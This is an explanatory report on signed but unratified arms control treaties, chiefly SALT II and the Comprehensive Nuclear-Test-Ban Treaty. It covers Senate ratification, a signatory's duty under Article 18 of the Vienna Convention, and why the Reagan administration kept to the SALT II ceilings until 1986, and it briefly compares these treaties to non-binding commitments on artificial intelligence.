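# Signed but unratified arms control treaties, from SALT II to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

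## How a treaty passes from signature to legal force

An arms control treaty, which limits the weapons states may build, deploy or test, normally acquires legal force in stages. A government signs early in the process to accept the text and show that it intends to join, usually before the terms bind it. Some treaties never get further, including two of the best-known nuclear agreements. SALT II, the product of the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union. Their leaders signed it in 1979. It never took legal effect, but both countries kept to its main numerical limits until late 1986. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, but North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear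 device this century, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Here, observance means staying within an agreement's limits, whatever the reason and whether or not the law requires it. Understanding why states observe agreements that do not bind them, and why they stop, is also useful outside the nuclear field, because many of the promises that governments and companies have made about artificial intelligence have no legal force either.

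### From negotiation to entry into force

Negotiators must first agree on a text. For SALT II this took almost seven years. Talks began in November 1972, the two sides reached a basic framework in November 1974, and they signed on 18 June 1979, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that works by consensus, negotiated the CTBT. Its delegates failed to reach consensus in August 1996, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026) recounts, and the text went to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. Adoption fixed the wording but did not bind any state. President Bill Clinton signed the treaty two weeks later, on the day it opened for signature.

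Most modern treaties require ratification, by which a state formally accepts the treaty as legally binding, though a few agreements bind on signature alone. According to Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), the parties to a two-state treaty exchange their instruments of ratification, while each party to a larger treaty deposits one with an agreed depositary. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for the CTBT. Each state's constitution determines how its government ratifies a treaty, and in the United States the process goes through the Senate.

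The president submits the treaty, and the Senate refers it to its Committee on Foreign Relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can report the treaty back favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not die when a Congress ends, but the committee must report it again if the full Senate had not finished with it. When the treaty reaches the floor, senators may amend its text and then turn to a "resolution of ratification", which gives the Senate's advice and consent. The resolution needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so thirty-four can block it if all hundred are there.

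The Senate needs a two-thirds vote to postpone a treaty indefinitely, which disposes of it for good, just as it does to approve one. A treaty that half the Senate supports can therefore remain pending for decades, because neither its supporters nor its opponents have enough votes.

Senators can also attach conditions to their consent, including reservations, which change the obligations the United States accepts. Mulligan writes that, under established practice, the president cannot ratify a treaty without accepting the conditions. The CTBT leaves less room for compromise because Article XV forbids reservations to its articles and annexes, so a senator who dislikes one article cannot bargain for an American exemption from it.

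In the United States, the president ratifies treaties, though people often say the Senate does. The Senate lawyer Arthur Rynearson explains in an interview on the U.S. Senate website that the Senate's consent is necessary but not sufficient, and that a president who has obtained it may still decline to ratify. A treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it only when it enters into force, and each treaty has its own conditions for that.

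### Where a signed treaty can stall

The full Senate never voted on SALT II. President Jimmy Carter sent the treaty to the Senate four days after signing it, and it met considerable resistance there. On 3 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay considering it. The following year the Reagan administration announced that it would not ratify the treaty.

The US Senate rejected the CTBT by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999, but it could still approve the treaty in future (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021). The defeat did not cancel Clinton's signature. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but did not bring the treaty to a vote.

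Worldwide, the obstacle is Article XIV of the treaty, which requires ratification by all 44 states named in an annex (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them deposits its instrument of ratification. The drafters chose the 44 by a mechanical test, which let them name every state with relevant technology without accusing any of wanting a bomb. A state is on the list if it belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in that year's session, and appeared in one of two International Atomic Energy Agency tables, which list power reactors and research reactors. The list includes the nuclear powers, as well as Bangladesh, Colombia and Peru.

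Each of the 44 states can thus block the treaty from entering into force. The other states cannot easily vote to change this, because the treaty's amendment procedure is available only after entry into force. Article XIV instead provides for a recurring conference of the states that have ratified, which may agree on measures "to accelerate the ratification process" but has no power to waive the requirement.

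The count shows how much hangs on this one article. The treaty organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), put the figures in July 2026 at 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The latest ratification was Tonga's on 7 July, which Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, reported. A Russian newspaper explainer from mid-November, Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT"), gives the same totals. Tonga is not one of the 44, so its ratification brought entry into force no closer. Of those that count, 35 have ratified and nine have not:

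- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but never ratified.
- Russia signed, ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The Council on Foreign Relations also mistakenly lists Indonesia among the states whose ratifications are missing. *History of the Treaty*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), includes Indonesia among the 35 that have ratified.

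The number of ratifications can also fall, as it did when Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Russia did so to "mirror" the position of the United States, as the Arms Control Association puts it, which has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia remains a signatory and still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's aim.

### Who can end a promise, and at what cost

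A treaty is hardest to leave once it is in force, but the formal requirements for leaving are still light. The CTBT and SALT II have nearly identical withdrawal clauses. A party may withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it is the sole judge of whether they have. Under the CTBT, it must also send its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council. A state that stayed in the CTBT and cheated would face stronger consequences once the treaty was in force, because members could request an on-site inspection, suspend the state's rights and recommend collective measures.

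The U.S. Constitution "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated," according to congressional researchers quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) calls the debate over Congress's role in ending a treaty largely unresolved. A president who withdraws from a ratified treaty may therefore face a domestic dispute. Limits with legal force can also expire, as New START's binding ceilings on American and Russian strategic forces did in February 2026.

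An unratified treaty's exit clause is not yet in force, so a signatory need not wait six months to leave. Its remaining legal duty lasts only until it makes plain that it does not intend to join. A US president can do that alone, by announcement, but the United States then loses the other side's restraint if that restraint depended on its own. Carter said in 1980 that the United States would comply with SALT II as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a similar statement.

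A political commitment is a public promise between governments that is not legally binding. The usual American example is the nuclear deal that the Obama administration and other governments reached with Iran in 2015. The Congressional Research Service concluded that if the administration was right to treat the deal as non-binding, no law stopped a later president from leaving it. The later edition of the Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* notes that some observers thought a Security Council resolution had since made parts of the deal binding. More recently, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in a declaration they made in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the declaration's nuclear language "modest and non-committal". A government that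 breaks a political commitment damages its reputation and faces whatever its partners do in response. Mulligan acknowledges that the moral and political incentives to comply can still be significant.

A moratorium is a halt that a state can declare and end on its own. The main drawback of ending one is that other states may follow. Comănescu (2026) reports in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* that in November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the nuclear agencies in Vienna, described the testing halts as voluntary and national, and said that Russia would have to answer any foreign test with proportionate countermeasures.

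These categories overlap in practice. The United States has signed but not ratified the CTBT, and it stopped testing in 1992, four years before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty's legal status alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an American government refrains from testing because of the treaty, the older national policy, or some other reason.

### What counts as political backing

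If leaving a commitment has few legal consequences, the commitment must depend on political backing, which is the support of those able to sustain it. This backing has five possible sources, and some can be present without the others.

The leader is the most visible participant and can often end a promise just by announcing it. The legislature can withhold consent from a treaty, but it can also use its control of spending to hold a reluctant president to limits. According to NTI, Congress and the Reagan administration agreed in 1987 that the United States would stay under some of the SALT II ceilings, although Reagan himself strongly opposed this.

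Agencies or companies then carry out the promise. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department maintains the warheads, quickly denied any plan to resume testing, and eleven months later no test had taken place. The episode shows that an order to break a promise needs people to execute it, though it does not prove that officials restrained the president, who may never have meant a nuclear explosion. For a promise about AI, the people who would execute such an order usually work at a company.

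Public support is harder to measure. It includes people harmed by the forbidden activity, such as Tina Cordova, co-founder of a group for New Mexicans exposed to test fallout. She told the General Assembly about cancer across the generations of her family, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports. The last source of support is the foreign partner, whose restraint gives the others a reason for theirs. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said his country would resume testing only if Washington did so first, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). This kind of support lasts only while everyone believes the others are keeping their promise, and Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

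A commitment outlasts its backing only if it survives the loss of the support that created it. A promise that lasts twenty years under leaders who all favour it has not been tested in this way, even if a new president takes office who wants the same thing. Trump's first administration declined to ask the Senate for another vote on the CTBT, yet pledged not to resume explosive testing unless the safety and effectiveness of the arsenal required it. The president no longer supported the treaty but still supported restraint on testing. When a promise does survive the loss of its original support, other support has often replaced it, and one then has to ask where the new support came from.

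### Weapons terms and dates

SALT II counted launchers, meaning the silos, submarine tubes and other devices that fire missiles. Satellites can see a silo far more easily than they can count missiles in a shed. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and flies more than 5,500 kilometres, while a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from the sea. Both can carry multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads on one missile that can each be aimed at a different target. A cruise missile flies through the air under power, like a small pilotless aircraft. SALT II defined a cruise-missile bomber as a heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

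The ceilings were nested. Each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, falling to 2,250 from 1981. Of these, at most 1,320 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles or bombers carrying cruise missiles. At most 1,200 could be launchers of MIRVed missiles, and at most 820 could be launchers of MIRVed ICBMs. Ballistic missiles dropped from aircraft, a rarely used category, counted towards every ceiling except the last. A launcher counted once however many warheads its missile carried, so a state could add warheads without exceeding any ceiling.

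The SALT II dates below follow NTI's chronology, except for the American breach of the 1,320 ceiling. NTI lists it under 1985, but it came after Reagan's May 1986 announcement.

| Date | Treaty | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | SALT II | Talks begin |
| 18 June 1979 | SALT II | The United States and the Soviet Union sign |
| 3 January 1980 | SALT II | Carter asks the Senate to delay |
| 31 December 1985 | SALT II | The term written into the treaty runs out |
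| 27 May 1986 | SALT II | Reagan announces the end of American observance |
| 28 November 1986 | SALT II | The United States exceeds the 1,320 ceiling |
| 2 October 1992 | Before the CTBT | President George H. W. Bush signs a law restricting American tests |
| 24 September 1996 | CTBT | The treaty opens for signature; Clinton signs |
| 13 October 1999 | CTBT | The US Senate refuses its consent |
| 30 June 2000 | CTBT | Russia ratifies |
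| November 2023 | CTBT | Russia revokes its ratification |
| 7 July 2026 | CTBT | Tonga becomes the 179th state to ratify |

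## What the law requires of a state that has signed but not ratified

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has one legal duty from its signature, which is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's aim. Lawyers take this rule, called the object-and-purpose obligation, from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. If the rule required signatories to obey a treaty's limits, it would help explain why states observed SALT II and the test ban, but if it required very little, they must have had mostly other reasons.

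### Article 18 and its origins

*The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, by Kritsiotis, counts seven uses of the phrase "object and purpose" in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 18 requires a state to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose in two situations. Under paragraph (a), the duty starts when a state signs and lasts until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Paragraph (b) applies to a state that has agreed to be bound and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, provided that this is not "unduly delayed". The article does not list the forbidden acts or say what form an announcement must take. The Convention covers only written agreements governed by international law, so a political commitment does not create this duty.

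The United States signed the Vienna Convention on 24 April 1970 but has not ratified it, and the Senate has never given its consent. Article 18 can therefore bind the United States only as customary international law, the body of rules that states generally follow out of a sense of legal obligation. American officials have repeatedly accepted that it does. In a 1971 letter published in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), the State Department called the rule "widely recognized" in custom, and Secretary of State Colin Powell reaffirmed that view in 2001. The Department is more cautious about the Convention as a whole. It regards "many of the provisions" as custom, according to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014).

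The law professor Curtis Bradley, in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution* (2007), cites several scholars who doubt that Article 18 reflects customary international law or who think its extent is uncertain.

Bradley also argues, mainly from the rule's drafting history, that the duty is narrower than many lawyers assume. The International Law Commission, a UN body, spent about two decades drafting the Convention under four successive lead drafters. The first, J. L. Brierly, thought the duty was moral rather than legal. His successor, Hersch Lauterpacht, considered it legal but confined it to bad-faith acts aimed at depriving the other side of the treaty's benefits. A typical breach would be for a state to sign a treaty requiring it to return certain objects, then destroy them before ratifying. Bradley concludes that the rule forbids only acts that would substantially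 undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or to benefit from it, after ratification.

Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, whom Bradley quotes, read the rule more broadly and hold that a treaty's core obligations bind a state once it signs. Bradley objects that ratification would then add little, and that a president could use a signature to impose obligations for which the Constitution requires the Senate's consent. In *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty*, Jonas and Saunders instead read the rule as preserving the situation at the time of signature so that legislatures can review the treaty.

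The text supports Bradley's reading, since "defeating" a treaty's purpose takes more than breaking one of its terms. The drafting history is a weaker guide for the CTBT, because the Commission had mainly two-party treaties in mind, as one of its members said in 1965.

### SALT II: one bomber too many

The ceilings were the core of SALT II, so on the broad reading a single cruise-missile bomber above the limit of 1,320 would have broken the rule. On Bradley's reading it would not have, because a government could retire the bomber before the treaty bound it and then comply in full. His own arms control example is more extreme. In it, a signatory to a treaty that requires percentage cuts secretly and substantially enlarges its arsenal before ratifying. He calls even that case less certain. SALT II set fixed ceilings rather than percentage cuts, so building extra launchers before ratifying would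 not have raised the number a state could keep.

Other breaches would have been harder to reverse. The treaty allowed each side to flight-test only one new type of ICBM, and engineers keep what they learn from a forbidden test even if they scrap the missile. It also banned encrypting radio data from missile tests where this would impede verification. Each side learned about the other's missiles partly by watching those tests, so a signatory that encrypted the data might have left its partner unable to check some of the limits even after ratification. On the narrow reading, such acts come closer to defeating the treaty than an extra bomber does.

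By the time the United States exceeded the ceiling, however, its duty under Article 18 had probably ended. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1982 that "we consider SALT II dead and have so informed the Soviets", as Bradley records. SALT II had only two signatories, so informing the Soviets was probably all the notice required.

In May of the same year, Reagan promised not to undercut the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This did not contradict Haig, because Article 18 depends on whether a state intends to join a treaty, and a government can observe the limits in a treaty it does not intend to ratify. From then on, American observance was a matter of policy. When Reagan accused Moscow of violations in 1984 and 1985, he said it had broken a "political commitment", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

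SALT II's expiry at the end of 1985 is a separate reason to think that the duty had ended. The rule protects a treaty's future operation, and a state that ratified SALT II on 1 January 1986 would have accepted no limits, since even a full party would have been free of the ceilings by then. The argument that the duty survived is that paragraph (a) gives only one way for it to end, which is for the state to make clear that it will not join. Still, the American breach of the 1,320 ceiling in November 1986 came after both the disavowal and the expiry date, and it is difficult to call it a violation of Article 18.

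### The test ban: a single explosion

Article I of the CTBT, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", so there is no ceiling that a state could slightly exceed. In September 2016 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, jointly stated that any such explosion would defeat the CTBT's object and purpose, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018). Carlson (2019) writes that most, but not all, lawyers agree.

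Bradley argues that a state that signs a treaty against the death penalty and continues to execute people does not defeat the treaty, because it can stop once it ratifies. Those who doubt that signing the CTBT rules out testing can argue similarly that a state could test once, ratify the treaty and never test again. Sean Murphy, another legal scholar whom Bradley cites, wrote in 2000 that the United States presumably still had a signatory's duty, but that it was unclear whether this ruled out testing.

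But Bradley treats human rights treaties as a special case because states receive no direct benefit from one another's compliance. A test ban is different because a country that tests keeps its new design knowledge after it joins, and its rivals may test in reply, so the ban would benefit everyone less. An explosion could therefore fail even Bradley's narrow standard. Jonas and Saunders's reading leads to a similar result for the United States, which had already stopped testing when it signed. The case against very small experiments is weaker because, as Small Wars Journal's *Testing "On An Equal Basis" or a Three-Way Arms Control Agreement* (2026) notes, the treaty does not define an explosion.

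### Whether the United States still has the duty

Within weeks of the Senate's 1999 vote on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the Clinton administration and the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, publicly disagreed about the vote's legal effect.

The argument for a continuing duty is that Clinton's signature created the duty, which lasts until the United States makes clear that it will not join the treaty. Presidents sign and ratify treaties, so it is for the president to declare that intention, and Clinton still wanted to ratify. The day after the Senate vote, he told reporters that the signature still bound the United States unless a president erased it. The Senate could also vote again, and Nagan and Slemmens (2010) see no legal obstacle to that.

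Lott's side argued from the Constitution, under which the United States cannot join a treaty without the Senate's consent. The Senate had refused, and the treaty had not won even a simple majority. Lott's side held that this refusal settled the country's position, and Lott said the vote released the United States from any obligations as a signatory.

The Senate's vote against the test ban treaty in October 1999 prevented ratification at the time, but it is weak evidence that the United States intended never to join, because a later Senate might decide otherwise. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention about 40 years after signing it. Bradley wants to protect the Senate's role in treaty-making, yet he considers the executive a proper institution to announce that the country will not join.

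That makes later statements by the executive harder to reconcile with the view that the duty continues. In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told the Foreign Relations Committee in writing that the United States "does not support the CTBT and will not become a party to it". Article 18 requires a clear intention not to become a party but prescribes no particular document. Rice spoke plainly and had the authority to speak for the government. If that is enough, the duty ended in 2005.

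The opposing argument is that a state must formally notify the other signatories, whereas Rice was answering a senator's question. Her government had given formal notice for another treaty in 2002, so it knew how to do so. It had also not answered a 2003 letter from Senator Jon Kyl asking about the CTBT's status. Bradley thinks the 2002 notice made it harder for the administration to claim it had escaped its duties under treaties it had denounced less formally.

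If Rice's answer did end the duty, it is unclear whether Obama's 2009 pledge to pursue ratification revived it, because Article 18 does not address a change of mind. The first Trump administration later said it would not seek ratification, a weaker statement than Rice's because a government can decline to ask for a vote without ruling out the treaty permanently. Kommersant reports that Biden reversed the policy on paper but that nothing followed in practice.

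After the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on the test ban in 2016, Congress declared in a defence act that the resolution did not oblige the United States to refrain from acts against the treaty's object and purpose, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018). The declaration covered only the resolution and did not settle what Clinton's signature requires. The duty to refrain from such acts probably continues until the United States formally disavows the signature, but an administration that wanted to test would have a serious argument to the contrary.

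### How states leave

A government can remove most of the doubt by writing to the treaty's depositary. On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, informed the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party to the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. He wrote that it therefore had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". Clinton had signed the statute on 31 December 2000, shortly before leaving office. People called the letter "unsigning", although the signature remained on the treaty.

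Bradley suggests that the Bush administration wanted to forestall claims that it had to assist the court. The administration also planned to sign agreements with other countries not to surrender Americans to the court, and it may have worried that critics would call these an attempt to defeat the statute's purpose. By 2005 it had about 100 such agreements. In July 2019 the Trump administration sent a similar notice about the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. The United States had signed that treaty in 2013.

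In 2023, Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT but kept its signature. This moved it from paragraph (b) of Article 18 to paragraph (a), which may not have loosened its duty at all. A state that has ratified can argue that entry into force has been "unduly delayed", and the CTBT has waited thirty years under what *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg* (Koplow, 2017) describes as a unique requirement for 44 named ratifications. Paragraph (a) has no such time limit. The revocation withdrew Russia's consent to be bound if the treaty ever takes effect. Russia later completed its part of the treaty's monitoring network, in December 2023, and according to Kommersant its 32 facilities form the second-largest national segment after the American one.

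Customary law can bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. If the test ban has become customary law, a notice like Bolton's would not free a state to test. Carlson calls the claim that it has become customary law disputable.

### What the duty adds without a court

No court is likely to resolve these disputes. Under the CTBT text published by the Centre for International Law, the treaty's conference and executive council may request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, but they cannot use that power until the treaty enters into force.

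The duty therefore affects what governments announce more than what they can do. A president could send a letter to end the duty and claim to be free to test the same day. The letter would still warn other governments and put the decision on record, which a president may want to avoid. The Bush administration usually resisted attempts to expand international law, yet it took the trouble to formally end its duties under the Rome Statute.

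Signatories also have reason to deny that they have tested. When the United States accused China in February 2026 of a secret explosion in 2020, China called the claim groundless. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) quotes several Chinese replies, none of which asserts a right to test. This is weak evidence that Article 18 has force, since China would have had political reasons to deny the accusation anyway.

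For a government considering a nuclear test, the more likely penalty is still that other states will test too. Kommersant reports that Russian agencies already have instructions to prepare the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya in case the United States tests.

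## SALT II from signature to the end of American observance

By 1982 the Reagan administration had told Moscow that it considered SALT II dead, so a signatory's legal duty can hardly explain why American forces stayed under the treaty's ceilings for another four years. A better explanation, based on declassified records of the president's meetings, is that most of his advisers disliked the treaty, but until 1986 enough of them thought that abandoning it would do more harm than observing it.

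### What the two sides signed

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. Two of its nested ceilings later constrained American forces. One allowed 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles, and the other allowed a combined total of 1,320 of those launchers and bombers armed with cruise missiles.

At signature each government also declared the strategic weapons it already had. The figures in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* add up to 2,283 delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers) for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union. To meet the overall ceiling of 2,250, the United States would have had to scrap 33 and the Soviet Union 254. Both could still add MIRVed missiles, because the ceiling for their launchers was 1,200 and the United States declared 1,046 and the Soviet Union 752. Reagan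 later called this the treaty's most basic problem.

The counting rules mattered as much as the ceilings. A submarine's launchers counted from the day it began sea trials, and a bomber counted once it left the workshop that had equipped it to carry cruise missiles. Weapons in storage or under repair still counted. A government could remove weapons from the total only by dismantling them under agreed procedures, so a navy could not make room for a new submarine by unloading the missiles from an old one.

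The treaty allowed each side one new type of ICBM. It defined a missile as "new" if it differed from those tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or type of fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them).

### A treaty the Senate never voted on

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 9 to 6 in November 1979 to recommend SALT II. In December the Armed Services Committee voted 10 to 0, with seven abstentions, for a report that found the treaty, as it stood, contrary to American security interests. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan a few days later, and Carter then asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, though he did not withdraw it.

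Reagan (1986), in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, claimed that the treaty had been "clearly headed for defeat" before Carter made this request. The committee votes give the claim some support. Approval needed two thirds of the senators voting, and even in the friendlier committee only 60 per cent voted in favour. But the two committees made up a minority of the Senate, and Carter could still have won over doubtful senators by accepting conditions. The treaty was in serious trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but without a floor vote nobody can show that it was certain to fail. Reagan was also careless about this history in private, telling his advisers in November 1986 that a Democratic Senate had refused to ratify SALT II, when the Senate had never voted on it.

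### How the promise changed

In 1980 Carter had said that the United States would comply with the treaty. In May 1982 Reagan made a weaker, conditional promise that it would not "undercut" the treaty, and he made the same promise about the expired SALT I agreement of 1972. He wanted a favourable atmosphere for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), the talks on a new treaty that were about to begin. The Soviet Union made a matching policy commitment, according to a presidential directive in the CIA's *National Security Decision Directive Consultation on U.S. Interim Restraint Policy*.

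For three years this interim restraint required little of the United States. In 1985, however, the navy was about to send its seventh Trident missile submarine to sea, which would put the country over the ceiling of 1,200. On 10 June Reagan announced that he would dismantle an older Poseidon submarine to make room. In his statement, published by the Reagan Library (1985), he presented this as a way to give the Soviet Union time to show restraint of its own.

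Reagan also added conditions: at each new American deployment, he would consider whether the Soviet Union had corrected its violations, reversed its military build-up and negotiated seriously in Geneva. SALT II required neither a general reversal of the build-up nor progress in later talks, so the Soviet Union could have kept every term of the treaty and still not met his conditions. The Soviet government replied through its news agency, Tass, that the United States was "crawling" out of the treaty instead of renouncing it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

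The treaty's term ended on 31 December 1985. Eight days earlier, the president's spokesman, Larry Speakes, had said that American policy would not change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. But the administration was reluctant to call its policy compliance. In *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes*, Speakes (1986) said that Reagan had dismantled the Poseidon "not to comply or abide by an unratified, expired treaty" but to give Moscow time.

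### Why Reagan stayed within a treaty he opposed

Reagan campaigned against SALT II in 1980, calling it "fatally flawed". On 3 June 1985 he met with his National Security Council to decide whether to keep observing it, and wrote in his diary that evening that "frankly I dont have the answer yet". The State Department published the minutes in *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

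Secretary of State George Shultz made the main strategic argument for staying within the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union had open missile production lines and a proven mobile ICBM, so it could expand faster than the United States if the limits collapsed. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied that the Soviet Union could add 7,000 warheads without exceeding the limits. The director of central intelligence, William Casey, also thought that continued restraint would do little to hold Moscow back. These views are compatible because the treaty capped launchers more tightly than warheads. The Soviet Union could add many warheads to its existing launchers under the treaty and still be likely to build more launchers without it.

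Military leaders did not press for either course. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that keeping or retiring the older missiles would make little difference to the outcome of a war, as long as Congress paid for the full modernisation programme. He considered the matter largely political. His successor, Admiral William Crowe, gave similar advice in April 1986.

Reagan had political reasons to stay within the SALT II limits. His administration needed money from Congress for its missile defence programme and for the MX, or Peacekeeper, a new ten-warhead ICBM. It also needed European governments to keep accepting American medium-range missiles on their territory. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* warned Reagan in April 1986 that all of this would become far harder if he broke the numerical limits without a strong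 military reason. Talking points for a meeting that month, in *Memorandum From William Wright, Robert Linhard, and Sven Kraemer*, record that 53 senators had asked Reagan to continue the policy through 1986. Another 34 wanted a military response to Soviet violations, and some of them asked him to keep the submarines. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had written to praise the policy as "an important act of statesmanship".

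Staying within the limits was also cheap. The Poseidon submarines due for retirement were old, and their reactor cores were nearly exhausted. Poindexter put the cost of dismantling one at $20 million to $22 million, while an overhaul would cost $167 million. Reagan asked his advisers in March 1986 why anyone would keep using "something on its last legs".

Kenneth Adelman, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned Reagan that the longer he abided by SALT II, the more it became "the Reagan treaty" and the less it was Carter's. By then Reagan had observed the treaty for much longer than Carter had. Adelman's remark appears in *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting*, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

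### The arithmetic of submarines and bombers

The American count of MIRVed launchers can be calculated from the 1979 declaration, which listed 550 on land and 496 at sea. Each new Trident submarine added 24 launchers and each retired Poseidon removed 16. The table adds each new submarine before subtracting the ones retired to make room for it.

| Step | Change | MIRVed missile launchers | Position against 1,200 |
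|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of June 1979 | | 1,046 | 154 under |
| First six Tridents | +144 | 1,190 | 10 under |
| Seventh Trident, 1985 | +24 | 1,214 | 14 over |
| One Poseidon retired, 1985 | −16 | 1,198 | 2 under |
| Eighth Trident, May 1986 | +24 | 1,222 | 22 over |
| Two Poseidons retired, 1986 | −32 | 1,190 | 10 under |

The navy had to retire one Poseidon submarine for the seventh Trident submarine and two for the eighth, because removing only one in 1986 would have left 1,206 launchers. It retired the Sam Rayburn in 1985 and the Nathan Hale and Nathanael Greene in 1986.

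Cruise-missile bombers counted towards the ceiling of 1,320 but not the ceiling of 1,200. With 1,190 missile launchers, the United States would exceed the higher ceiling if it had more than 130 such bombers.

Official documents from 1986 agree with this reconstruction. Poindexter's April memorandum gives 16 missiles for each Poseidon and says that the eighth Trident would require two retirements. It also says that the issue would next arise with the 131st bomber, which is possible only if 1,190 missile launchers remained. Adding back the two Poseidons' 32 launchers and subtracting the eighth Trident's 24 gives 1,198 for April 1986.

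As the bomber programme grew, the United States would have had to retire more and more existing weapons to stay within the treaty's limits. Weinberger expected 194 B-52s to carry cruise missiles, 64 more than the ceiling allowed. To offset them all, the navy would have had to retire four more Poseidon submarines, not counting any retirements needed to offset later Tridents or the new B-1 bomber.

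### American charges and Soviet replies

Washington's most serious charge concerned the SS-25, a mobile ICBM with a single warhead. The Soviet Union had already tested one new type, the SS-24, so the United States called the SS-25 a forbidden second new type. Moscow classed it as a modernised SS-13, an older missile tested well before the cut-off date. The dispute was therefore over whether the two missiles differed by more than 5 per cent in the listed measurements. Reagan called the violation "clear and irreversible", and by November 1986 Weinberger counted 70 deployed SS-25s.

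The other main complaint was that the Soviet Union encrypted nearly all the telemetry, or radio data, from its missile tests, which made it harder to check compliance with key terms of the treaty. SALT II permitted some encryption, so the two sides could disagree about how much was too much. The Soviet Union denied that any of the disputed actions were violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Break SALT II Limit on Friday*. In *National Security Decision Directive 227* (in *Foreign Relations of the United States*), Reagan secretly told the Pentagon to keep open the option of encrypting telemetry from American tests as well, though not from those of the new Trident D-5 missile.

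The total number of Soviet delivery vehicles was also disputed. *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* (Holmes, 1985), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, put the Soviet Union at least 250 above the ceiling of 2,250. But the schedule for dismantling weapons was to begin only when the treaty entered into force, which it never did. American officials generally used a looser measure, the 2,504 delivery vehicles that the Soviet Union had declared at signature.

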